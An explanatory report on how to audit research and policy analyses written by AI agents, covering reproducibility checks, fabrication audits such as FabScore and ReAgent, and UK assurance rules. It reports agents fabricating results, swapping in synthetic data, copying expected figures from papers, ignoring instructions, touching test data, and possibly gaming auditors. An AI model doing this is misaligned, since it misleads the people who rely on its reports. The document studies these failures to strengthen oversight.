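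Thirty-six quarters are also too few for firm conclusions. Even Run 2's advantage over the simple average was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). When Shin rebuilt the whole dataset from current official figures, the results for Runs 1 and 2 hardly changed, but Run 3 went from 9% worse than the average to 4% better. For Run 3, we can conclude only that its 19% gain didn't last.

Run 2's success depends heavily on one component, which corrects each forecast by 80% of the most recent error. Without it, the gain on the held-back data falls from 19% to 1%. The evaluator assumes the previous quarter's growth is already known and uses revised figures, whereas a real forecaster has to wait for the growth figure and first sees an unrevised version. Fixing the evaluator in advance prevents the agent from changing these assumptions but doesn't make them realistic. The held-back test makes the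 same assumptions, so it can't show how much of the gain a forecaster would get in practice.

Opus 4.6 was trained on text that reached into 2025, which may also have included information about the held-back years. The agent could therefore have favoured methods that suit those years. Shin calls the held-back results "a guardrail rather than proof".

### What the log adds

Run 3's log shows how the agent overfitted. Its score fell from 1.50 to 1.35 by attempt 86 as it refined peLASSO. At attempt 138 it started blending in another method, and by attempt 201 the score was down to 1.22. Shin also tested two versions from before the blending on the held-back data. They were only 0.5% and 2% worse than the simple average, while the final version was 9% worse, so the last stretch of the search improved the score but made the forecasts less accurate.

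The log also shows when the agent stopped following its instructions. Shin wrote "Do not try to combine with other methods" but also told the agent to try "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. In Run 2, the agent abandoned peLASSO and built a new method that ranks the forecasters by their recent accuracy. In Run 3, it stayed closest to the assignment. Run 2 produced the best results on the held-back data and Run 3 the worst, so departing from the instructions isn't always harmful. But a ministry that asks for the effect of school breakfasts on all pupils doesn't want an agent to shift its analysis towards the poorest schools because the results look better there.

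Software can check whether the agent edited a forbidden file, but somebody has to read the log to find out whether a script still implements the method the researcher intended. Software can't easily check this because any script that produces a forecast gets a score.

Policy evaluation is harder to fit into this procedure than forecasting, because researchers can score a forecast once the actual growth rate is known but never observe the true effect of a policy. Shin points out that the loop would amount to "automated p-hacking" if the evaluator rewarded low p-values. In Shin's sketch of a study of education and wages, the agent may change only the control variables, and its score depends on how well the model predicts the wages of people outside the sample used to fit it.

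For school breakfasts, the evaluator could similarly score how well a script predicts absence in schools that never had the breakfasts, and hide the estimated effect until the search is over. The score would then not reward the agent for finding a large effect. This still wouldn't show that the comparison schools are a fair match for the pilot schools.

### The World Bank's checks of data and code

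Ordinary reproducibility checks start from the finished paper and don't count the attempts that came before it. At the World Bank, a team checks whether a working paper's data and code produce its results. The programme began in 2023, according to Jones (2024) in *Introducing Reproducible Research Standards at the World Bank*. Jones's *The World Bank’s Reproducible Research Initiative* reports that since September 2025 every working paper with empirical results has needed a verified package of data, code and documentation before publication. The bank can't rely on academic journals for these checks, because only about one in 20 of its working papers ends up in a journal that does them.

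The World Bank's *PRWP Reproducibility Protocol* sets out the procedure:

1. The reviewer confirms that the package starts from the original data, not from a file that the authors have already processed, and records where each dataset came from and when the authors obtained it.
2. The reviewer computes a hash of every data file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file.
3. On a clean installation of the software, the reviewer deletes the old results where possible and runs the code from start to finish.
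4. The reviewer runs everything again to see whether the results stay the same. Packages that take more than 24 hours are exempt.
5. The reviewer compares the output with the tables and figures in the paper. If the appendix has more than ten, a random ten are enough.

In the first year, only 17% of packages reproduced the paper exactly as submitted, while 6% needed small fixes and 77% needed substantive changes. Often the tables in the paper came from a different version of the code, or the authors had done some calculations by hand in Excel. By October 2025 the team had reviewed over 300 packages, and four out of five had needed changes. So an agency that finds such faults in an agent's work shouldn't assume that human analysts would have avoided them.

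The reviewers can also check analyses that use confidential data, such as government records of school attendance. The author shares a screen while the reviewer watches the code run, then sends the output files for comparison. For long analyses the reviewer sees only that the code starts, so this is weaker evidence than an independent run.

A successful check proves that the supplied code produces the published numbers from the supplied data. This rules out regressions that nobody ran and figures mistyped into a table. Jones says explicitly that the check does not review the methods, the quality of the data or code, or the validity of the research.

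The World Bank working paper *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025) illustrates the difference. It identifies countries that are better prepared for AI than their economies would predict, and its cover lists a verified package. Mandon chose the International Monetary Fund's readiness scores over a private consultancy's, mainly because of the fund's reputation and accountability. The verification confirms the calculations but doesn't show whether the fund's scores measure readiness well.

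Run 3 of Shin's experiment would probably pass all of the World Bank's checks. Its code is complete, the rules required it to give the same result every time, and its score matches the one reported in the paper. A reviewer who only reran it would confirm a 19% improvement but would not learn that the method failed on later data.

### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

A coding agent normally keeps revising its program until it runs, so a running program is weak evidence that the answer is right. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) tested language models on 40 statistical tasks in Stata, R and Python. The models could only write a script when used as chatbots, but as agents they could also run it, look at the output and revise it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, working as agents raised the success rate from 79% to 97%. In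 a version of the study with six models, the rate rose from 84% to 97%.

Galiani and colleagues divide the failures into loud ones, where the script crashes or leaves out a result, and silent ones, where it returns a wrong value. The agents eliminated almost all the loud failures, which a user would have noticed anyway, but only about half of the silent ones. If nearly all of the remaining 3% were silent, roughly 6% of the chatbots' scripts had failed silently and 10% loudly.

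The share of silent errors can be much larger when the agent also has to pick the right numbers from a database. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. Each question came up three times under each of four conditions:

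| What the model had | Programs that ran (of 90) | Correct answers (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the name of the dataset | 71 | 25 |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes and units | 69 | 46 |
| Also up to three attempts, with error messages | 90 | 69 |
| Also up to three attempts, without error messages | 87 | 69 |

With error messages, every program eventually ran, but 21 of the 90 answers were wrong. Starting afresh produced just as many correct answers. An error message can help the model fix a crash, but there is no such message when a program runs with total population instead of the labour force. The description of the dataset helped far more with such mistakes, reducing the cases in which the model selected the wrong data from 39 to 4. An agency can therefore prevent many silent errors by giving its agents proper documentation of its data.

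Necula's checking program also made errors. In an earlier run, the instructions didn't specify how to label units or ranked countries, and the program rejected correct answers whose labels differed from the ones it expected. This made accuracy in the condition with error messages look 23 points lower than it was. İlter's first count of fabricated references had a similar problem.

Agents that check their own work also miss silent errors. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examines 580 failed runs of DS-STAR, a data analysis agent that repeatedly verifies its plans and results. In 405 of them, the agent returned incorrect results that looked normal and reported no problem.

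### Agents as reproducers

Agents could take over much of the World Bank reviewers' work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* presents a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers. In each task, an agent receives a study's data and code and has to report particular results. Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code reproduced every tested result in 78% of the papers, and Codex did so in 36%. Newer models would probably do better.

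These rates apply to papers whose code is known to work. Apart from ten tasks with missing data or code, the benchmark includes only results that were identical when people ran the code three times. At the World Bank, by contrast, most packages failed at first. The agents still had to handle some ordinary faults, such as missing software and file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code got around all of them, while Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of the tasks. An auditor should ask for a list of the agent's changes to the code, because a repair can also change the result.

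The ten impossible tasks test whether an agent reports that it can't reproduce a result. Without the published paper, both agents recognized all ten. When they also received the paper as a PDF, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it. The PDF slightly improved accuracy across all tasks, so a reviewer who looked only at the overall score would have missed this drop.

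Prompts that asked for the closest match to the published results reduced Codex's accuracy on the impossible tasks further, to 60%. Claude Code scored 70%, slightly better than with the PDF alone, though the difference is only two answers out of 30. Claude Code's accuracy therefore seems to have fallen because it had the paper, not because of the prompt. Even knowing the paper's identity may help an agent find the answer. On 28 papers from an older benchmark, both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. Without these, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

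An agency can avoid this problem by splitting the World Bank's procedure into two steps. An agent runs the code without access to the paper, and a simple program then compares the output with the published tables.

### Writing the code again from the methods section

Re-running the original code repeats any mistake in it. A stricter test is to write new code from the paper's description of its methods. If the original code departs from that description, the new code should give a different result.

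In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues tested agents on 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. Agents then had to fill in the tables using only the data and the extracted methods. In early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them, which supports the benchmark's warning about PDFs.

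Depending on the system, between 78% and 91% of the agents' estimates had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. In the best system, GPT-5.4 with an open-source tool called OpenCode, more than 80% of the estimates also fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. (These figures leave out estimates that the agents failed to produce, about a fifth of the total.)

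Kohler and colleagues then had another agent compare the old and new code to find the cause of each discrepancy. The most common cause was papers describing their methods incompletely or incorrectly, followed by mistakes by the agents. In one case, the paper didn't explain how the dataset recorded party membership, and Claude Code assumed that Democrats were listed as 100 instead of 200. A careful human could have made the same mistake. Because a model identified the causes, the share of discrepancies attributed to each is approximate.

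A failed reproduction therefore doesn't prove that the original result is wrong. It helps the auditor decide what to check, and the auditor can normally find out what the authors did by reading the original code. If a ministry can't reproduce its own breakfast evaluation from the methods section, the report should at least describe the methods better.

Each kind of check detects different faults in such an evaluation:

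| Fault | Run the code again | Write new code from the methods section | Test on held-back data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table contains a figure from an old version of the code | Detects it | Probably detects it | Misses it |
| The code compares schools at only one point in time, although the report describes changes over time | Misses it | Probably detects it | Misses it |
| The agent reported the largest of 200 estimates | Misses it | Misses it | Probably detects it |
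| Schools began recording late pupils as present | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Rewriting the code is quick and cheap enough to do routinely. The best system in Kohler and colleagues' test needed about 35 minutes and $7.54 per paper. But one attempt isn't enough. When they repeated the test on 20 papers with two of the other systems, about half of the estimates differed between runs by more than the original study's margin of error. An auditor should run several attempts and start by checking the results that none of them reproduce.

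## Audits of agent-written papers with and without code and logs

A reviewer may ask an agency for the code and run logs behind a report. To test how much these help, researchers have given auditors agent-written papers with and without them. Most of the tests use machine-learning papers, in which an agent builds a model and reports how well it performs, and most of the auditors are AI models.

Some of the findings should also apply to policy work. An agent that replaces a missing dataset with invented numbers, or reports only the best of many results, can do the same with school attendance records, and the evidence would be in the same kinds of files. The error rates are less likely to apply, because a machine-learning paper consists mostly of scores that a program can recompute from public data, while a policy report may also rely on interviews, laws and confidential records. In a report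 on free school breakfasts, an audit of the artefacts can show that an estimate came from the analysis described, but not that the comparison schools were a fair match.

### What a finished paper hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that write whole machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task so that neither system could have seen it in training. In one experiment they made 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data wrong, so even a perfect method would score about 80% or 70%. Three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported 100% accuracy, and another reported 97.5%. The system had sometimes swapped the supplied data for a smaller or synthetic dataset, and its papers didn't always mention this.

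Another experiment tested how the systems choose what to report by having each one pick the best of five versions of a project. Luo and colleagues then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the worst results in development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 went from never picking that version to picking it 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%. A policy agent that picks its specification by the size of the estimate makes the same mistake, and readers can't detect it from a paper that presents only the chosen version.

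Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect four kinds of fault. For each kind they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Correct with the paper only | Correct with the paper, code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
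| Misused performance measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Only the best results reported | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. When it also had the code and logs, it caught 78.3% of the faults but flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. In ordinary use, where most projects don't have a given fault, false alarms would make up a larger share of its flags than in this test, as they do with reference checkers.

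The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the instructions told the auditor which fault to look for. Luo and colleagues had also planted some of the faults. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind current models, which would probably do better with the same files.

Later papers cite different figures for this comparison. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 53.7% and 81.5% and cites a 2026 version of the study. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives 55.0% and 82.0% but cites the 2025 version. Luo and colleagues may have revised their results. All three pairs show a gain of 23 to 28 percentage points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the version, but anyone quoting the figures should say which version they used.

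Better prose makes faults harder to detect from the paper alone. For a detection test, *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) had a model write papers around tables of invented values, starting from the themes and abstracts of real research. This realistic context made the tables look more credible than they would have alone.

### How FabScore decides that a claim is fabricated

*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, is the largest of these audits and covers 144 AI-written papers and the code published with them. A coding agent lists every numerical result and figure in a paper as a separate claim. It compares each claim with the code and any saved logs, runs the code if the comparison is inconclusive, and records a verdict.

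| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, logs or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those the paper describes | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The number conflicts with the logs or a new run | 3.0% |
| Unverifiable | There is no relevant code, or too little evidence | 28.8% |

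FabScore has six verdicts because it divides unverifiable claims into those with no code and those with too little evidence. The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2%. One conference submission defined a "success rate" as the share of attempts that reached a goal, and reported 85.5%. Its script generated that figure by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, without counting any attempts.

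Chen and colleagues use the word "fabrication" broadly, so the 21.2% also includes wrong formulas and other programming errors. Their breakdown of causes allows a narrower count of roughly 790 claims, or 11%, covering only simulated or fixed values, made-up data, and results that are impossible or conflict with the logs or a new run. This count is approximate because an AI model sorted the claims by cause.

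Unverifiable claims also lower the fabrication rate. Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. FabScore labelled 11.7% of the claims in its accepted papers as fabricated, compared with 53.6% in a sample of rejected ones. But 68.5% of the claims in the accepted papers were unverifiable. Among the claims FabScore could check, the rates were 37% for accepted papers and 64% for rejected ones, a much smaller difference. An agency that publishes a fabrication rate should also publish the share of unverifiable claims. Otherwise, an author could lower the rate by supplying less code.

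The conference's AI reviewers missed most of these problems. FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 Agents4Science papers, and the AI reviews had raised concerns about only 142 of them, a miss rate of 86.2%. The reviewers caught about half of the data fabrications but only a tenth of the experiment fabrications. They usually caught a fabrication because the paper contradicted itself, and only 4.1% of the successful reviews mentioned a mismatch between the code and the text. Like Project APE's judge, the reviewers mainly assessed how the paper read.

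The 86.2% may overstate the number of separate oversights. The 38 papers average 27 fabricated claims each, and one fake function can invalidate every number in a table. A reviewer who overlooked that function would have missed dozens of claims. An AI judge also decided whether each review had covered a claim.

FabScore's flags are reliable, but it probably misses many fabrications. Six experts, working in pairs, checked its 144 flags in 30 papers and confirmed 142, a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 98.6%. They didn't look for fabrications it had missed, so Chen and colleagues could not measure recall, the share of faults that an auditor catches.

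Chen and colleagues' comparison of two coding agents gives an upper limit on the share of problems Claude Code caught. The 142 confirmed flags came from Claude Code. On the same 30 papers, Codex raised 337 flags, and the experts confirmed 270 of them. If both agents were checking the same claims, Claude Code caught at most 142 of 270, or 53%. They used Claude Code for the full audit because it raised fewer false alarms, so the 21.2% is more likely to be too low than too high, at least under their broad definition.

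### One number, step by step

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, describe ReAgent, a system that audits a paper's claims against its code. VeriLoop does something similar but relies more on simple mechanical checks. Suppose an agent's evaluation claims that free breakfasts reduced absence by 1.843 days per pupil per year across all pilot schools (an invented figure). An audit that combines the two methods has five steps:

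1. **Extract the claim.** ReAgent records the result together with the data, method, settings and place in the report. Here "all pilot schools" is as much a part of the claim as 1.843.
2. **Find the code.** The auditor locates the script that produces the figure and compares what it does with the methods section.
3. **Match the number to the run log.** VeriLoop searches the logs for 1.843, allowing for rounding and some changes of unit. It also flags a number with the wrong sign, a number that isn't in the log the report cites for it, and an estimate whose margin of error never appears on the same line of a log.
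4. **Run the code again.** ReAgent may correct a file path or install missing software, but may not change the method.
5. **Record a verdict.** ReAgent labels the result of the new run as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. It judges separately whether the code fits the description, and saves the commands and outputs so that a person can check both decisions.

Suppose the log contains a change of −1.843 days and the new run gives the same figure, so the number passes steps 3 and 4. But in step 2 the auditor noticed that the script leaves out schools with incomplete registers, which the report doesn't mention. The auditor should therefore record both that the number is reproducible and that the claim about all pilot schools is wrong.

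Shen and colleagues reproduced the reported results of 33 real projects and found that eight had code that didn't match the claims. ReAgent detected seven of the eight. One project claimed to have improved estimates on IHDP, a standard test for methods that estimate the effect of a treatment, but the reported gain came from a different technique than the one the paper named. A ministry that copied the technique from the paper would not have been using the one that produced the result.

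The "blocked" verdict prevents unfair accusations. One paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent's partial run produced only 30.66. The cause was a missing trained model, whose file actually contained a web page. ReAgent recorded the result as blocked because nobody could tell whether the original score was right. Confidential attendance records would create the same situation in a policy audit.

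Matching a report's numbers to its logs can also miss mistakes. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, a script calculated errors for separate segments of the data but divided them by the size of the whole dataset. The program finished normally, and the wrong results went into both the log and the report, so only an auditor who understood the formula could find the mistake.

VeriLoop's search for untraced numbers also covers only figures with three or more decimal places. Policy reports usually round more heavily, so the search would skip a figure like "1.8 days". If the search included such figures, it could treat an untraced one as traced, because 1.8 is likely to appear somewhere in a long log by coincidence. It would be better for the agent to record which line of which log each figure came from.

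### How often the auditors are wrong

Shen and colleagues started with 188 agent-written projects but excluded 92, mostly because data or trained models were unavailable. People checked the code of the remaining 96 and found at least one mismatch with the paper in 28. The counts below follow from the published accuracy and recall of three auditors, all using GPT-5.4.

| Auditor | Faulty projects caught (of 28) | Sound projects wrongly flagged (of 68) |
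|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |
| Codex, without ReAgent's procedure | 19 | 47 |
| Luo and colleagues' auditor, adapted for this task | 28 | 66 |

The adapted auditor caught every fault, but it flagged 94 of the 96 projects, which makes it useless for deciding where to look. The comparison is somewhat unfair because that auditor was designed for other kinds of fault. Even ReAgent was wrong in 16 of its 39 flags. An auditor that approved every project would have caught no faults, but it would have judged 68 projects correctly, only seven fewer than ReAgent.

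ReAgent correctly decided whether a new run supported the reported results in 90.6% of cases, compared with 79.2% for Codex. In one case, Codex ran a simplified version of an experiment to save computing time and wrongly concluded that the result could not be verified. ReAgent got both the code and the new run right in 70.8% of projects, compared with 35.4% for Codex.

VeriLoop's main test was much smaller, with seven faulty projects and nine sound ones. Its mechanical checks, which cost almost nothing to run, flagged five of the faulty projects and two of the sound ones. Codex then read the files and judged all 16 projects correctly. With so few faulty projects, catching all seven is compatible with a true recall as low as 65%. Blocking every project flagged by either the mechanical checks or Codex would have caught all seven faulty projects but also blocked two sound ones. Yang and colleagues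 therefore suggest having the AI auditor decide on doubtful numbers.

One of the five mechanical catches was accidental. A report gave a year's sales as 720.591, although the monthly values in its log add up to 720.587. VeriLoop flagged the report because of 28 other figures in converted units, and still flagged it after Yang and colleagues corrected the total. A flag on a faulty report doesn't prove that the checker found the fault, so an auditor should read the reason for the flag before counting it as a success.

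Yang and colleagues also tried the mechanical checks on 18 new reports that they had judged sound. The checks wrongly flagged two of 289 numbers. One was a midpoint that the code had calculated but not printed, and the other came straight from the input data. Because none of the reports had a fault, the test could not measure how many faults the checks would miss. In seven published papers from another research system, AI-Researcher, the checks found 25 table values that either appeared in no log or were higher than the logged values.

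A benchmark from November 2026 shows how much the choice of auditor matters. In *ReproBridge* (2026), one agent tries to reproduce a paper's results, and an AI auditor rejects matching numbers that it considers invalid. Two people checked 818 outcomes from eight papers and compared their verdicts with those of two AI auditors:

| Auditor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 88.6% | 79.5% |
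| Claude | 85.7% | 61.5% |

False alarms made up 11% of Codex's rejections and 14% of Claude's, and Claude missed more than a third of the invalid results. On one set of 838 matching results, Codex rejected 51 and Claude rejected four. An agency's view of how common invalid results are would therefore depend heavily on which auditor it used.

### How the organization of records affects an audit

An auditor with complete files may still fail to find the one they need. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by organizing the records while the agent works. DiscoveryAgent divides a project into hypotheses and each hypothesis into smaller queries. For every query, it saves the question, a report on the answer and, where relevant, a snapshot of the code. An audit agent can go from a claim to the query behind it and rerun the work from that point, without searching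 through one long log.

Queen and colleagues inserted errors into claims and had the same auditor look for them. On DiscoveryAgent's records it reached an F1 of 96.5%, a measure that combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

They report that auditors find errors at higher rates in this system than in earlier AI scientist systems. But inserted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. In VeriLoop's test, every AI auditor caught all five errors that the researchers had inserted, but one auditor missed one of the two natural errors.

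In a study with human participants, some could question the audit agent and others had only the paper and code. The proportion of findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high in the first group. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the organized records from the effect of having an AI assistant.

The records were also useful during the research. Audit agents discovered that DiscoveryAgent had accessed test data while developing a model. Queen and colleagues found the round when this happened, went back to an earlier saved state, closed the gap that had allowed the access, and repeated the affected work. With only a final report, they would have had to either discard the whole project or trust all of it.

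In one case study close to policy work, DiscoveryAgent and an economist found that homeowners' insurance premiums in Florida rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023. The poorest quarter of households spent 6.6% of their income on premiums in 2023, up from 4.9% in 2018, while the richest quarter spent 1.2%, up from 1.0%. A reviewer could trace the 6.6% to the query that produced it, but would still have to decide whether the income data were suitable.

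*FARS* (2026), which presents a system that writes research papers without human help, pairs expert reviews of the papers' hypotheses, experiments and contributions with an integrity audit of each paper's source files. It uses both because current AI reviewers aren't designed to detect invented citations, unverifiable results or methods that differ from the code. Experts who read only the text would also have trouble detecting the last two, so the audit covers problems they could miss.

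FARS also did best in FabScore's audit. Of the 1,352 claims in its 30 papers, FabScore verified 97.9% and labelled 0.4% as fabricated. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS benefits from newer models and a more elaborate division of work between agents. Its record-keeping probably helped too, since only 1.7% of its claims were unverifiable. Three of the papers still contained fabrications. One reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but the project's results file recorded 2.2.

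### Whether an AI auditor is independent of an AI author

The evidence for using a different company's model as the auditor is mixed. In VeriLoop's test, Claude Haiku wrote the project with the wrong divisor. As an auditor, the same model caught its own mistake in all six attempts, while Claude Sonnet, a larger model from the same company, missed it in all six. Codex, from another company, caught it every time. This is only one mistake, but it shows that a model doesn't necessarily overlook its own errors.

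Yang and colleagues also summarize a larger study by Tae-Eun Song of 900 review sessions. Review by a different model did not consistently beat review by the same model. Combining the two raised the share of faults caught from 42.7% to 56.7%, so a second model is worth adding, though the two together still missed over 40% of the faults.

More readings help less if the auditors tend to miss the same faults. If sixteen readings each missed half of the faults independently, all of them would miss only about one fault in 65,000. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), two families of models read 81 faulty scientific programs sixteen times. Every reading missed the same seven faults in one version of the test and the same 19 in the other. Independent readings would each have had to miss at least 86% of the faults to produce these results.

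However, shared blind spots may not be the main reason. Both of the study's raters judged that for most of the missed faults, the written description didn't make clear what the code was supposed to do. Some of the programs may be correct, because experts have found errors in the benchmark's answers. When the description is unclear, another auditor won't help, and the author has to write a clearer methods section.

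An auditor can also lose its independence by relying on the author's account of the work. VeriLoop gives its auditor the files and a list of possible defects, but not the author agent's summary. When Yang and colleagues added the summary for two Claude models, the majority verdict didn't change on any of the 16 projects. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, and leaving out the summary takes no extra work.

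A bigger risk is that author agents learn to satisfy the auditor. If every number must appear in a log, an agent can print an invented number there. VeriLoop also searches the code for printed constants, but an agent could find a less obvious way to insert invented numbers. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping some checks secret from the author agent and running them only once, for the same reason that Shin's held-back data could be used only once.

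Liu and colleagues model how authors and reviewers adapt to each other. Let x be the share of authors who write mainly to please reviewers, and y the share of reviews that rely on superficial signals. The advantage of each practice over its careful alternative is

authors: α + β × y

reviewers: γ + κ × x

Superficial reviewing makes it more rewarding to write for reviewers, and a large number of such papers makes superficial reviewing more tempting. If α = −2 and β = 5, for example, writing for reviewers becomes worthwhile once more than 40% of reviews are superficial. When both α and γ are negative and the feedback is strong enough, the system can settle into either careful work or mass production with weak review. A small reform may then achieve nothing, because people return to their earlier behavior unless the reform moves the system past the tipping point. The model's inputs are illustrative,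 so it can't predict where that point lies for a government agency.

Problems found in an audit also have to affect the decision to publish. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers without running real experiments. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of the papers. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave a score high enough for acceptance. An agency should decide in advance which findings stop publication, so that a good overall score can't outweigh them.

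### What human spot checks add

To measure how often the AI auditor is wrong, people have to check both claims it flagged and claims it approved. FabScore's experts checked only flagged claims, so their review couldn't show how often the auditor approved claims it should have flagged. A reviewer with limited time should therefore split the sample between the two groups.

The size of the second group determines how much reassurance it gives. If a person checks n approved claims at random and finds no errors, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about

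3 / n

If an audit checks thirty claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%. With a hundred claims, it could be as high as 3%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but one faulty script can affect dozens of claims. Thirty claims from thirty different scripts are therefore much more informative than thirty rows of one table. *ReproBridge* has this weakness, since its 818 outcomes come from only eight papers.

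Human verdicts need checking as well. One report in VeriLoop's test gave a model's accuracy as 99.75%, with a confidence interval from 99.65% to 99.85%. The interval wasn't in any log, and Yang and colleagues first classified it as fabricated. They later reclassified it as sound, because the report explained the calculation and anyone could repeat it using the logged 25 errors in 10,000 cases. Codex missed no faults under the final label, but would have missed one in eight under the first. Before an audit begins, an agency should write down how its auditors must treat such figures, and it should have two people label the difficult cases separately.

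## UK government and Cochrane rules on who answers for an analysis

When the errors in Deloitte's welfare review came out, the firm, the department and the minister's office referred questions to one another. Two sets of rules are meant to settle who is responsible for an analysis before it is published. One covers analysis for the UK government. The other comes from researchers associated with Cochrane, an international network that publishes reviews of health research, and covers evidence syntheses, which combine the existing research on a question.

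An invented case shows how both work. A housing ministry will fund mediation between landlords and tenants who are behind on their rent if it reduces evictions by at least 10%. An agent finds three studies and drafts a review. The Carrow study followed 100 tenants without a comparison group and found that evictions fell by 40%. Two randomized trials, with 2,000 tenants each, found falls of 4% and 6%.

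The agent gives the three studies equal weight, reports an average fall of 17%, and recommends funding. Weighted by number of tenants, the average would be 6%, or 5% without Carrow. The agent cites every study correctly, so a reference check finds nothing wrong.

### Four roles in the Aqua Book

The UK rules are in the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), a guide to quality assurance that replaces an edition from 2015. It divides a project between four roles:

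- The commissioner requests the analysis, sets out the requirements and accepts the result as fit for purpose.
- The analyst designs the method, does the work and checks it.
- The assurer reviews the analyst's checks, adds others where necessary and reports errors.
- The approver scrutinizes the work of both and confirms that the checks were adequate.

A team can fill a role, but one individual is accountable for it overall. On a small project one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. An agent can therefore do the analyst's work, and a second agent could run some of the assurer's checks, but two different people must hold those roles and answer for the work.

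The checks consist of verification that the analysis meets its specification and validation that it suits its purpose. If the ministry specified "the average effect across all studies", the figure of 17% passes verification but fails validation, because the ministry wanted to know whether mediation works and the average depends mostly on a study that can't show this.

A department that commissions analysis from an outside body stays accountable for it, even if that body supplies the analyst, the assurer and the approver. The UK Government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 010*, which the Aqua Book supports, applies to anyone who carries out analysis on the government's behalf, including consultants. Under these rules, a British department in the position of Deloitte's client would also have been accountable for the errors.

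### The records an assurer needs

The first record is a specification signed by the commissioner. It sets out the question, the limits of the work and the level of assurance required, and here it would include the 10% threshold. The analyst then writes a design document with the methods and planned checks. During the work, the analyst logs data, assumptions and decisions. An entry in the decisions log gives the decision, its date and reason, who made it and who signed it off. At the end, an assurance statement describes the checks and known limitations.

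The choice to weight the three housing studies equally belongs in the decisions log. But the agent made that choice without telling anyone, so it will be missing unless someone reads the run log and copies out the choices that affect the result. An assurer who sees an average in the report but no decision about weights in the decisions log should ask where the weights came from.

The Aqua Book requires ("shall") independent assurance and basic documentation, but only recommends ("should") a decisions log, which analysts can omit if they explain why. It would be sensible to require the log for agents' work. A human analyst can usually remember why they chose a method, but an agent asked about it later may invent a plausible reason.

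### Checking in proportion to the stakes

All government analysis needs some independent assurance, but the amount depends on the risk, which combines the likelihood of an error with the damage it would do. Analysts can rarely reduce the damage, so extra checks mainly make errors less likely. The Government Analysis Function advises more assurance when a decision rests heavily on one analysis, when the method is new or complex, and when the public will be affected.

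The mediation review meets all of these conditions, so a colleague's quick read would not be enough. If the risk is high, the team has to consider further checks, or stop the work or transfer the risk. If the ministry must go ahead anyway, the commissioner should fully understand the risk. If there was too little time for proper checks, the assurance statement should record this.

If the ministry wanted the review only as background for an internal meeting, much lighter checks would do. But people often reuse a document for something more important than its original purpose. The commissioner is supposed to use the analysis only as specified, and reusing it for a bigger decision should trigger a new assessment.

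### Advice on AI and opaque models

AI models usually count as "black box" models, whose users can see the inputs and outputs but not how the model works. Before using one, the commissioner and the analyst should discuss whether it suits the problem and whether the organization has the skills to manage it. Because nobody can inspect the model's reasoning, more depends on the design of the analysis and on experts who check the output. The approver has to sign off that the team has dealt with the risks and ethical concerns.

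Most of this advice concerns models that make predictions. It recommends testing a model on data not used to design it, adding automatic checks for unexpected behaviour, and watching for worse performance as conditions change. This would suit a model that predicts which tenants will face eviction, because the ministry can later see who did.

A research agent is harder to test this way. It makes dozens of choices about what to search for, which studies to read and how to combine them, and often no later outcome shows whether it chose well. It is better to hold these choices to the same standard as a junior analyst's, with a named person who reviews and records the important ones.

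### What authors must justify and report

The RAISE guidance on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis consists of three papers. The first gives recommendations for each role, the second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them (Thomas and Hair, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*). More than 30 authors have worked on the papers since a first version appeared in September 2024.

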